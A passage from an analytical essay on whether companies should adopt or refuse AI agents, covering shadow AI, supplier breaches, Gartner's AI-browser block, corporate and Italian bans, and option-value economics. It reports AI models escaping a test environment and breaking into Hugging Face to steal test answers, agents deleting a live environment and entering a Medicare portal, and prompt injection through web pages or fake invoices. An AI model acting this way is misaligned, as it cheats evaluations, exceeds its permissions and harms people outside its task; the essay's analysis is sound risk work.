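The figures for workers and for organisations are also more compatible than they look. If each employee had a 27% chance of having used an unauthorised tool, independently of the others, a firm with ten employees would have about a 96% chance of at least one user (1 − 0.73¹⁰). Almost every large company would have one, even if most of its staff obeyed the rules. The percentage of organisations with any unapproved AI therefore depends heavily on their size and does not show how much work relies on the tools.

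The security team can list the outside programs that staff have connected to company accounts and watch traffic from company computers, but it cannot see a clerk photograph an invoice with a private phone. Randolph Barr, CISO of Cequence Security, told SecureWorld that "anyone with a browser can wire up an agent over lunch," whereas an application once needed engineering or IT staff to set it up.

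When an employee accepts an AI tool's terms alone, the company usually has no contract with the provider and has to rely on workplace rules and technical settings instead. If the tool became unavailable, the employee might only work more slowly. But if a clerk has used a private chatbot for a year to reconcile payments, the accounts department may not realise it depends on the chatbot until the monthly figures are late.

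An employee's own agent can do more harm than a chatbot because it usually runs with the employee's permissions. A TechRadar article by a director at the cyber-risk company Resilience describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly among users. Cisco's researchers tested the top-ranked extension in OpenClaw's public collection and found that it secretly sent data to an attacker's server. People had downloaded the extension thousands of times.

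### Code that an AI wrote

The invoice company's accounting software may contain AI-written code, either from the vendor or from the open-source packages the vendor used. Brockway describes a development team in which AI wrote more than 90% of the production code and did much of the reviewing. The team's security checks were still designed for changes written by people. This is one consultant's account of one team, so it doesn't show how common the practice is or whether the code was worse than before.

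Customers can hardly tell whether AI helped write the software they use. Some vendors supply a software bill of materials, which lists the names and versions of the packages in a program but does not normally show whether a person or an AI wrote them. Even the vendor may not know, because volunteers who contribute to open-source packages need not mention using AI.

A customer could ask a vendor to promise that it used no AI on the code, but would struggle to verify this. Asking for the tests and reviews that any code should pass would be better, and Brockway likewise recommends applying the same security scans and human review to AI-written code without exception. Open-source licences generally provide code as it is, without a warranty, so a customer can refuse AI-written code only by using something else or by no longer updating. Not updating is also risky, because updates fix security flaws.

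Unlike the other kinds of indirect dependence, finished code runs without the AI that wrote it. If every coding assistant disappeared, a company's accounting software would still work, though repairs might take longer, especially if the vendor's programmers no longer understood their own product. The customer is exposed to mistakes the AI has already made, but relies on the AI's continued operation only for future fixes and features.

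### Two breaches through AI tools

In August 2025 thieves used Salesloft Drift, a website chatbot that helped sales teams deal with visitors, to reach the records of companies that had installed it. Many customers had connected the chatbot to Salesforce, an online service for customer records, through OAuth tokens, which are stored permissions that let one program use an account in another without the password. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers used stolen tokens to export large amounts of data between 8 and 18 August and then searched it for passwords and access keys. Austin Larsen, a Google analyst, told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

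One of them was the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, which had put the chatbot on its website. According to Cloudflare (2025), the attacker copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes on 17 August. Customers had sometimes pasted passwords or keys into their requests for help. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text, saw no suspicious activity with any of them, and replaced them all. Salesloft cut the chatbot's connections to Salesforce on 20 August, but Cloudflare didn't hear about the breach until 23 August. It notified its affected customers on 2 September, 16 days after the theft.

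Cloudflare had chosen the chatbot and accepted responsibility for that choice, but the customers whose support cases the attacker copied had no say in which programs could read their requests.

In 2026 an AI tool exposed customers of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, even though Vercel had never bought the tool. A Vercel employee had used a work account to sign up for an office suite from Context.ai that could let AI agents act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the employee granted the suite "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's settings appear to have let those permissions apply to the company's Google Workspace. An intruder broke into Context.ai's systems in March and probably stole the OAuth tokens there.

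According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account and moved on to internal systems. There the attacker read environment variables, the settings in which customers store values such as database passwords and access keys. A limited group of customers lost values that they had not marked as sensitive, and Vercel later found a few more affected accounts. It told customers that deleting their Vercel accounts would not be enough, because a stolen key could still open their other systems. Trend Micro cites a single customer's post on X saying that OpenAI had warned of a leaked key on 10 April, which would be nine days before Vercel published its bulletin.

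Vercel's customers could have examined Vercel thoroughly without finding Context.ai, because it was not one of Vercel's suppliers. Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* calls this a definition gap rather than a procurement gap. Supplier reviews start from a list of suppliers, which doesn't include a tool that one employee signed up for.

These cases show that a company can be harmed by an AI tool it never chose. They are weaker evidence about the risks of AI itself, because neither Cloudflare nor Vercel reports that a model made a mistake or that anyone used prompt injection. The attackers used stored permissions, and could have done the same through a calendar program with those permissions. AI agents do make the problem more likely, because they need access to other programs to act, so a company that provides agents to many users may hold a large collection of tokens worth stealing.

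### Whether dependence is a reason to adopt

There is good evidence that many organisations rely on suppliers' AI and that most large ones probably have some AI tools they did not approve. It is plausible that many companies already have agents too, but the evidence for this comes mainly from vendors and often doesn't distinguish agents from simpler tools.

Existing exposure to AI through suppliers and employees is not in itself a reason for a company to add its own agent. Suppose the invoice company already expects to lose $100,000 a year from such exposure, and the payment assistant would raise that to $160,000. The company expects to lose the first $100,000 whether or not it adopts the assistant, so that loss is no reason to choose either option. The assistant's savings could justify adopting it, as could evidence that adoption would reduce the $100,000, for example because a ban drives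 employees towards hidden tools.

Brockway argues that pausing adoption "is not on the table", since companies have already rebuilt their work around AI and undoing this would cost more than most could bear. This is a good reason not to remove the payroll firm's AI, but it has little bearing on a payment assistant the company hasn't installed yet, because refusing it would not undo anything.

If a supplier's AI drafts a bill with the wrong price, a clerk can compare the bill with the contract before paying. A hijacked payment assistant inside the company could make payments itself, using its own login. However, the company can decide how much authority its own agent gets. In the British survey, 80% of financial firms had deployed agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Firms have much less influence over how their suppliers set up AI.

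Whether an AI tool holds credentials to a company's systems matters more than who owns it. The Drift chatbot belonged to a supplier, but its token gave access to Cloudflare's customer records. A model that a supplier uses to draft bills, without access to the customer's systems, is less dangerous than a supplier's chatbot with such a token. A company that refuses to use its own agents but lets a supplier's agent into its accounts takes on much of the risk it meant to avoid.

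The evidence on indirect dependence is therefore a stronger reason to check suppliers than to adopt agents. Brockway recommends listing the AI in use, the accounts it can act through and the data that leaves the company. The invoice company could also record which suppliers use AI, whose models receive its data, whether the AI can act in its systems and how the work would continue without it. It could ask vendors for notice before they turn on a new AI feature, a way to switch the feature off and a deadline for reporting breaches. A small customer won't get all of this from a large vendor, but the answers would still help it decide what to share.

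Better questions would not have uncovered Context.ai at Vercel. Vercel could have blocked the connection by requiring an administrator's approval before an employee linked an outside program to a work account. Its customers had no control over that setting and could limit the damage only by marking their keys as sensitive, giving each key as little access as possible and replacing the keys regularly.

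## Whether refusing AI agents reduces the risk

Supporters of engagement say a company cannot remove the risk of AI agents by refusing them. That depends on what the company refuses and which harm it wants to avoid. A ban can keep an invoice assistant away from the payment software, but it does not stop a criminal from using an agent to break in.

### Kinds of refusal

The invoice company could refuse agents in at least four ways. It could ban them all, including those built into software it already owns. It could block one class of product, such as AI browsers, and still consider the invoice assistant. It could allow agents but keep sensitive data, such as contracts and bank details, away from them. Or it could postpone the decision and set a date to review the evidence.

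These policies fail in different ways. A total ban is hard to enforce because software updates can add agents to programs the staff already use. A block on a product class depends on how well the class is defined. A ban on giving agents sensitive data limits leaks but not actions, so an agent with no access to contracts could still delete a folder or send a customer the wrong email. A delay pending review becomes a permanent ban if nobody does the review.

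Companies often combine product blocks, data bans and delays, as Samsung did in May 2023. Its consumer division, which makes phones and home appliances, barred staff from using ChatGPT and similar chatbots on devices at work. Samsung described this ban as temporary. KED Global reports that outside work, the same employees could use chatbots but could not enter company information. The chip division restricted the tools without banning them.

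### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

The best-known advice to refuse agents came from Gartner in December 2025. TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers* quotes the analysts Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts, who wrote that CISOs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future." An AI browser, such as Perplexity's Comet or OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, is a web browser with an assistant that can read pages and act on them for the user.

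Gartner's analysts called for a pause on AI browsers because of the data they share and the actions they take. A browser's sidebar assistant can send the content of open tabs to the vendor's servers, where the user's company loses control of it. A malicious web page can use prompt injection to make the browser act against its user. The browser may also enter a password on a fake site, or make mistakes without an attacker, such as booking the wrong flight. The analysts also worried that employees would have the browser complete their compulsory security training, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*. They blamed default settings that favor convenience over security.

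The analysts' case against AI browsers also included "other potential risks that are yet to be discovered" in such a young technology, according to Briefly's *Keep AI browsers out of your enterprise, warns Gartner*.

Gartner's advice was less absolute than its most quoted sentence, and the report's title ended with the words "for Now". A company could assess the AI service behind a browser and, if it found the security acceptable, allow the browser and teach employees to keep sensitive tabs closed while using the assistant. Gartner expected organisations with a low tolerance for risk to need a longer block because it thought agents' mistakes would remain a concern.

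Some critics attacked this exception, and their criticism supports a stricter ban. Will Tran of Spin.AI told TechNewsWorld that vendors will not let customers audit a model's inner workings. Akhil Verghese of Krazimo doubted that anyone could keep up with changes in the terms of service. If they are right, few companies could do the assessment needed to lift the block.

Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, which sells security training, argued in Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans rarely last and that companies should assess the AI services behind these browsers. His position is close to Gartner's exception, and differs mainly over what employees may do before the assessment is finished.

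*Gartner’s AI Browser Ban*, an opinion piece in Security Boulevard, raises a broader objection, calling the browser a symptom. Microsoft's Copilot is already built into Word and Outlook, and Slack and Zoom have AI features too, so a company that blocks Comet still has agents. The article also recommends several AI security products by name.

The block is incomplete, as the objection shows, but it can still remove some risk. According to the article, pasting a document into a chatbot carries the same danger of a leak as a sidebar that reads it. But an employee chooses which document to paste, whereas a sidebar may pick up whatever is open. An AI browser also reads pages written by strangers while its user is logged in to company systems. That combination makes prompt injection dangerous, and a company can avoid one instance of the combination by staying with an ordinary browser.

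An ordinary browser is harder to define. Thurrott's *Gartner* points out that Microsoft Edge meets Gartner's definition of an AI browser and that Google's Chrome is gaining agent features. A company that uses Edge as its standard browser would have to turn off the AI functions instead of blocking the program, and check after each update that they are still off.

Gartner also gave no date or test for ending the block. reddogsecurity's *Why CISOs Should Block AI Browsers Now (And What That Actually Means)* lists some conditions: vendors would have to provide prompt-injection defences that customers can verify, isolation of the model, logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, and settings that stop data leaving by default. These conditions make the refusal easier to review. However, one analyst Thurner and colleagues interviewed said that no reliable defence against prompt injection exists yet,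 so a company that insists on the first condition may wait a very long time.

Gartner does not appear to have formally revised the advice since, but it has taken a more practical line on the open-source agent OpenClaw. According to Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026), Gartner at first called OpenClaw's risks "unacceptable" and its design "insecure by default". By May it was offering a Chinese-language webinar, Gartner's *AI智能体与OpenClaw的安全风险与防御策略* (2026), which included advice on using OpenClaw safely. The announcement mentions employees' increasingly urgent demand for OpenClaw. The webinar suggests that some of Gartner's clients needed advice on supervision a few months after the warning, though it doesn't mean that Gartner now considers OpenClaw safe.

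### What became of the company bans

Companies faced a similar decision about chatbots. By May 2023, Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Verizon had banned or restricted ChatGPT, and many companies cited privacy concerns, according to Fortune's *Apple, Goldman Sachs, and Samsung among growing list of companies banning employees* (2023). A later Cisco survey found that 27% of organisations had banned public generative AI tools at least temporarily.

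Samsung's ban followed a real leak. *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) describes Korean reports that one employee uploaded confidential source code while asking ChatGPT to fix a database, and that another shared an entire meeting with it to get minutes. OpenAI said at the time that it could use what people typed to train its models. Samsung warned that employees who broke its security rules could lose their jobs, and promised to build its own tools for translating and summarising documents.

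Samsung bought OpenAI's product three years after blocking the company. OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced in June 2026 that all Samsung Electronics staff in Korea, and the whole consumer division worldwide, would get ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. AI News, comparing the rollout with the 2023 restrictions, notes that the business version includes data protection and controls over user access.

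Other companies reversed sooner. NBC Bay Area's *Why companies including JPMorgan and Walmart are opting for internal gen AI* reports that 18 months after restricting ChatGPT, JPMorgan Chase introduced its own assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, and released it to 60,000 employees. The IT services firm Ensono restricted public chatbots to protect its data, then gave all 3,500 employees an internal assistant. Jason Hishmeh, chief technology officer of the software company Varyence, had banned staff from putting confidential data into generative AI but came to see bans as only a temporary fix.

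A company that blocks a consumer chatbot, waits for a version with better data protection and then adopts it has successfully delayed adoption, so these reversals don't prove that bans fail. Samsung said from the start that it wanted to use the technology. The reversals suggest that few large companies found a permanent ban attractive, although a company that quietly kept its ban would be less likely to make the news. They don't show whether Samsung leaked less data between 2023 and 2026 than it would have without the ban, and Samsung's competitors may have gained something in those years that nobody has measured.

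Bans on OpenClaw in 2026 were narrower. In February, the Korean internet companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun told employees not to use it at work, according to Financial News (2026). Kakao's notice covered its internal network and work devices. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, lists Meta among the companies with a ban. Adversa AI, a security vendor, adds Google and Amazon, and says China barred OpenClaw from banks, state companies and government agencies.

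The reasons were more specific than in 2023. According to Adversa AI, within two months OpenClaw had a critical security flaw, more than 800 malicious extensions and tens of thousands of installations open to the internet, with authentication off by default. These known problems were enough to justify keeping it off company laptops, even without considering unknown risks.

Adversa AI nevertheless argues against a ban, because employees will find a way around it and the next agent will have another name. The arrival of new agents is a good objection to a list of forbidden products, but a weaker one to a rule that no outside program may connect to company accounts without approval, since that rule would also cover OpenClaw's successors. A company may also reasonably want to solve today's problem even if it will face a similar one next year.

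Kakao bans OpenClaw on its own computers but supports it for customers. Digital Today's *Kakao PlayMCP supports integration with open source AI OpenClaw* reports that users can connect the agent to Kakao's calendar, maps and messaging through one of the company's platforms. The two policies are compatible because an agent on an employee's laptop could reach Kakao's confidential data, while a customer's agent should reach only that customer's account. But Kakao's systems must still handle requests from OpenClaw, even though the company bans it internally.

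Governments have also combined warnings about AI agents with advice on using them. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) describes serious risks and productivity benefits, and refers readers to a case study on deploying OpenClaw responsibly.

### Italy's ban as an experiment

Company bans are hard to study because companies choose when to impose them and rarely publish the results. Italy's ban on ChatGPT, by contrast, came suddenly and applied to a whole country. The data protection authority blocked it at the end of March 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the block in late April after OpenAI responded.

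In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used the ban to study programmers. They collected the public activity of more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the four working days before the ban with four working days after it, leaving out the weekend and the Easter holiday.

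Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the other three countries from the change in Italy. Suppose the share of users who were active on a given day rose from 23% to 25% in Italy and from 23% to 24% in the other countries. The estimated effect of the ban would be an increase of one percentage point, assuming that Italy's share would otherwise have risen as much as theirs.

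The ban had no clear effect on overall output. About 23% of users did some productive work on GitHub on an average day, and the estimated effect of the ban was an increase of 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.9 points to a rise of about 2.1. Users did become less likely to close an issue (a reported bug or task), with the probability falling by 0.45 points from an average of 1.4%.

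Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, produced slightly more without ChatGPT. Their chance of doing productive work on a given day rose by about two percentage points, and project owners accepted more of the changes these users proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time on answers they could not recognise as faulty, but say ChatGPT may instead have been a distraction. The effect faded after the first two working days.

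Other researchers, at Washington University in St. Louis and the National University of Singapore, compared the stock market values of Italian firms during the ban and concluded that it had hurt productivity, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *A cautionary tale* (2023). The two results can both be right, because share prices reflect what investors expect, while the GitHub data show what programmers did in one week. Neither result helps much in estimating what a company loses by refusing a 2026 agent, which can do far more than ChatGPT could in 2023.

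Security teams can learn more from Kreitmeir and Raschky's evidence that people tried to get around the ban. They looked at Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, they estimated that the share of these searches in Italy was 52 percentage points higher than it would have been without the ban. Over the week, it averaged 21 points higher. They also found about 9% more people using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's address.

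Google reports searches on a relative scale, so the data doesn't show how many Italians evaded the ban. Those who did may also have used private devices, since many employers forbid VPNs on their networks. Some programmers had no need to evade the ban because it covered only one product, and they could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, or the chatbots Claude and Bard.

### Evasion and total harm

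A ban can reduce the total harm even if some people break it, as long as enough others obey it. Vendors often encourage security teams to see violations as proof that bans don't work. Palo Alto Networks' *Confronting the Risks of Shadow AI With Endpoint Application Control* cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. That is good evidence that some people break the rules, but not that bans fail to reduce harm.

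Suppose 400 of the invoice company's 1,000 employees use public AI tools, and each user causes an expected loss of $200 a year, for a total of $80,000. The company bans the tools, but 100 people keep using them in secret. Because they now avoid asking for advice and hide their mistakes, each causes an expected loss of $600, three times as much. The total falls to $60,000. The ban has therefore reduced the expected loss, even though a survey would correctly show that employees were evading it.

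If 200 people continue using agents despite the ban, the total harm rises to $120,000. In general, a ban reduces harm only if the fraction of users who continue, multiplied by the factor by which harm per user increases, is less than one. If harm per user triples, the ban increases total harm when more than a third of users continue. Published surveys rarely report that fraction and almost never report the increase in harm, so they cannot show whether bans work.

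The company should also compare the ban with supervised use. If an approved tool halved the original loss per user and all 400 people switched to it, the expected loss would be $40,000, less than under the ban. But the approved tool may attract people who had never used AI. With 800 users, the expected loss would return to $80,000, although the company would also get more work out of the tool. Chuvakin and Kaganovich need this comparison to support their recommendation of approved agents as the remedy for shadow agents, and their invented cases cannot provide it.

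Staff can also evade a ban on chatbots more easily than a ban on agents that need access to company software. An employee can copy a paragraph into a chatbot on a private phone without the company knowing. An agent that pays invoices needs access to the payment software, which the company controls. The company can require an administrator's approval for outside connections, the setting that would have stopped the one between Vercel and Context.ai. AI browsers are harder to stop because they can act through an employee's existing login without a separate connection. To keep them out, a company has to control which programs run on its computers and which private devices can reach its systems. Randolph Barr, the Cequence Security CISO, expects employees to try AI browsers at home and then use them at work.

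### Other people's agents

Even if its staff followed every rule, an organisation would still be exposed to other people's agents. This happened in July 2026 to Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from beginning to end. The intruder got in through the systems that process datasets, collected credentials, spread through several internal groups of computers over a weekend and reached a limited set of internal datasets. At the time of publication, Hugging Face had found no sign of tampering with the public models but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It did not know who was behind the attack or which model was involved.

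Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one it called even more capable (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). The models left their controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). No human attacker had picked Hugging Face as a target.

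An LLM that sorts security alerts helped Hugging Face detect the intrusion. The company then used analysis agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the intruder had done, which credentials it had touched and which of its actions were decoys. Hugging Face says this analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first sent the log to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face now advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

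Supporters of engagement can point out that Hugging Face's own policy on agents would not have kept OpenAI's models out, and that its experience with AI helped it respond. The second point supports using AI for defence more clearly than it supports using agents in general. An agent that reads a copy of a log doesn't need permission to pay suppliers or change customer records, so the invoice company could prepare one and still refuse the payment assistant. The company would find this harder than Hugging Face did, because Hugging Face's staff work with AI models every day and have the computers to run them. The claim about hours instead of days is also Hugging Face's own estimate, and no team did the same work by hand for comparison.

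Supporters of caution can point out that OpenAI built these models, employed specialists to test them and still failed to contain them. A mid-sized company has fewer specialists and less insight into the model it rents. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack and provide $100 million worth of computing power for building defences. OpenAI promised a technical report after its review and called the incident "unprecedented" in a statement to Fortune (*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026).

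It is unclear how far this applies to an invoice assistant. According to Hugging Face, the agents appeared to run on a framework built for security research, which gave them capabilities that an accounts department would have no reason to provide. A company could give its assistant far fewer tools. Still, nobody at OpenAI had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and a company cannot assume that its agent will pursue a goal only in the ways its operators intended.

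In June 2026, an agent given an ordinary research task got into the Australian Medicare statistics portal. A government office could ban its own staff from using agents and still have an outside agent get into such a portal, because the portal has to be open to the public.

Criminals could also use agents deliberately. Hugging Face warns that autonomous attack tools work at machine speed and make a broad, patient campaign cheaper to run. Before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face thought the intruder might be using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model that had none.

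A company can make such attacks harder without adopting agents of its own, by installing updates, limiting permissions and replacing stolen passwords. Hugging Face also took similar steps, closing the flaws the intruder had used, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials. AI may become more necessary if attacks this fast become common, because a team that needs days to read a log will fall behind an intruder that acts in minutes.

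### The authority that refusal removes

Refusal reliably removes the authority that an organisation would have given its own agent. If the invoice company never connects the assistant to its payment software, nobody can hijack the assistant to make a payment, and the assistant cannot pay the wrong supplier by mistake.

Companies have already suffered this kind of harm. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that someone at Amazon Web Services gave an agent the wrong permissions. The agent deleted and recreated a live environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. At Meta, an employee acted on an agent's advice and accidentally gave colleagues access to sensitive company and customer data, although Meta says there is no evidence that anyone looked at it.

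Neither incident would have happened the way it did without the agents. But the Amazon case also supports supervised adoption, because correct permissions might have prevented the outage while letting the company keep the agent. At Meta, a person made the final change, so limiting the agent's permissions might not have helped. A second person's review could have.

A company that refuses agents also avoids the risk that its agents could harm others. OpenAI's models harmed a company that had no part in the test. If the invoice assistant sent one supplier's prices to another, or followed a link into a supplier's systems and changed something there, the supplier would bear some of the damage despite having no say in the decision to use the agent. A company can easily leave this harm out when it weighs its own costs and savings.

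The benefit of refusing an AI agent depends on how much authority it would have had. Refusing an assistant that can change bank details and send payments removes a serious danger. The benefit is much smaller if the assistant can only compare invoices with contracts, and a clerk who is denied it may use a private chatbot for the same job.

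## Whether unknown risks are a reason to wait or to experiment

An agent's authority determines how much harm it could do, but not how likely that harm is. For a new kind of agent, a security team often cannot calculate the likelihood and may not have thought of every possible harm. Supporters of caution treat this ignorance as a reason to wait, while supporters of engagement treat it as a reason to start a small trial. Economists studied the same choice long before AI agents existed, and their work shows what each side has to assume.

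### Known odds, unknown odds and unimagined harms

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished two things that people commonly call risk. He used "risk" for cases in which people know, from calculation or past records, how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can form such a group, usually because the situation is close to unique.

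The chance that the invoice assistant misreads an amount is a risk in Knight's sense. The company can run the assistant on 10,000 old invoices whose correct amounts it knows. If the assistant misreads 20 of them, the error rate is about 0.2%, and a company that receives 50,000 similar invoices a year can expect about 100 errors. It can then compare the cost of those errors with the savings.

The chance that someone hijacks the assistant is uncertain. The security team knows what an attack would look like. For example, anyone can hide an instruction in a fake invoice. But the team has no data on how often this happens to companies of its size, and even data from last year would be a poor guide because attackers change their methods.

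Knight also briefly mentioned events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement. Nobody can give a current example of an unimagined harm, because describing it would make it an ordinary uncertainty. The nearest past example is probably the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by another company's AI model, which was looking for the answers to a test. A company listing its likely attackers a month earlier would have included criminals and foreign governments, but probably not an AI model like this. However, AI researchers had long discussed models that cheat on tests, so the break-in mainly surprised people outside that field. A security team can therefore learn about some of these harms by asking people who know more.

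The misreading rate stops being an unknown risk once the company has measured it, but hijacking and unimagined harms remain unknown. Knight thought that even true uncertainties become somewhat more regular when people group many cases together, so pooled records from hundreds of companies might eventually give hijacking something like known odds. Until then, a company has to work with rough estimates. Lawrence Gordon, an accounting professor who studies the economics of security, told a US House subcommittee in *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector* (2007) that the difficulty of estimating security risks is no excuse for not trying.

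### Why people avoid unknown odds

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg asked readers to imagine two urns with 100 balls each. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A player who draws the colour they bet on wins $100. With either urn, most people do not mind which colour they bet on. But whether they have to bet on red or black, they prefer to draw from the urn with the known mix.

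No set of probabilities fits these choices. A person who prefers the known urn for both red and black is acting as if each color had a chance below one half in the unknown urn, but the two chances have to add up to one.

Ellsberg's other example uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Adding yellow improves both bets equally, yet it reverses their preference. This violates the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a result that two options share should not affect the choice between them.

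Ellsberg's explanation was that people respond to the ambiguity of their information as well as to the odds. Ambiguity depends on how much information they have, how reliable it is and how consistent it is, so more information does not always reduce it. A CISO who has read a dozen vendor surveys with conflicting definitions may still have little confidence in any estimate. One of Ellsberg's examples of ambiguity is the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent, and security teams face the same kind of ambiguity when an attacker tries to hijack an AI agent.

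It is still debatable whether this aversion is an error. Ellsberg's evidence was informal and came partly from questioning fellow theorists. Some of them, including the economist Paul Samuelson, followed Savage's rules. Others, including Savage himself, broke the rules, thought about it and still wanted to break them.

A player who may choose the colour can toss a coin for it, as Ellsberg mentions in a footnote, and then has exactly an even chance of winning whatever the unknown urn contains. A company can't do the same, because it can't choose at random whether to profit from the agent being sound or from it being flawed. A player may also suspect that whoever filled the urn wants them to lose. A company has more reason to be suspicious than a player does, because attackers look for weak companies and the vendor usually knows more about an agent than the buyer.

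Avoiding an unknown risk is a mistake when resolving the uncertainty could not change the decision. An assistant that saves $200,000 a year but might cause a $3 million loss pays for itself on average if the yearly chance of that loss is below about 6.7%. If the security team cannot tell whether the chance is 1% or 5%, it should still adopt the assistant, because both figures are below 6.7%. If the chance could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 15%, the uncertainty could change the decision, so the company has a reason to pay for better information.

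A company can also make the mistake of worrying about unknown odds only when a risk is new. It is used to the risk that a clerk working without an AI assistant will pay a fraudulent invoice, or that someone in accounts is pasting contracts into a private chatbot, but it probably has not measured either one.

### What waiting is worth

Environmental economists worked out the value of delay in the 1970s. Their typical case was land that society could develop now, develop later or leave alone. Nobody can restore a wild valley after building on it, and people may later discover that it was worth more than they thought. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that an efficient policy in such cases will generally involve some restriction of the activity, which can fall well short of a ban.

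Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the reasoning in two periods. A planner who leaves the land alone in the first period can learn what it is worth and then choose the better use in the second. A planner who builds at once has already chosen. The value of keeping the choice open, called the option value, is

option value = E[max(build, preserve)] − max(E[build], E[preserve])

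where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the average result for someone who learns the truth and then picks the better use. The second is the result for someone who has to pick on the basis of averages alone. The first term can never be smaller, because a person who learns the truth can always ignore it. The result does not depend on any dislike of risk, so even a company that cares only about its average profit can gain by waiting. Fisher remarks that generations of analysts, himself included, simply used the averages.

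According to the OECD, waiting has value when uncertainty and irreversibility are combined with a chance to learn more. The argument for delay is therefore much stronger for an assistant that can send email than for one that can only sort files.

Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only because the decision maker is assumed to learn by waiting. In his model, information arrives over time whatever the planner does. That assumption is harder to make for an AI assistant, because somebody has to run the assistant, or something like it, before anyone can learn from it. A company that leaves the assistant switched off does not find out how it handles the company's invoices.

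Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn applied the idea to security managers in 2003, in an example they restate with Lei Zhou in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015). A company can hire a security consultancy for a nonrefundable $1 million, whether for a full year or the rest of it. The consultancy would prevent losses of either $40,000 or $200,000 a month. Both are equally likely, and the company will know which is right after one month. If it hires the consultancy immediately, it gains an average of 12 × $120,000 − $1,000,000 = $440,000. If it waits a month, there is a 50% chance that it learns the savings are high, signs, and gains 11 × $200,000 − $1,000,000 = $1,200,000. Otherwise it doesn't sign and gains nothing. The average gain from waiting is $600,000, so the option to wait is worth $160,000.

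The company in this example delays buying protection, so it remains exposed while it waits, whereas a company that postpones an agent avoids the agent's own risks. The company in the example also learns the answer without buying protection, since attackers break in whether or not it has hired anyone.

Learning from one's own losses can be expensive, though. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues mention the retailer Target, which discovered a major breach in December 2013. It then told investors it would speed up a planned investment of about $100 million in chip-enabled payment cards and readers.

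Information from other companies can remove part of the reason to wait. If reports from other members of an information-sharing group let the company predict the savings with 85% accuracy, its average gain rises to $646,000, because it can sign at once after a good forecast and still wait a month after a bad one. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues conclude that sharing information makes companies invest sooner. *Information sharing and deferral option in cybersecurity* (Cai and Zhao, 2023) finds, in a different model, that shared information can make delay less or more likely, depending on whether it is favourable or unfavourable. Honest reports of other companies' failures with agents would probably lengthen the wait, which would be justified if the failures were relevant.

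### Hard to foresee early, hard to change late

The theory of option value assumes that a decision maker who waits will still be free to choose. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, doubted that this freedom lasts. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling) quotes a passage from his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), in which he argued that people can control a technology in its early stages but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow." *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. When the pollution became obvious, whole economies already depended on cars.

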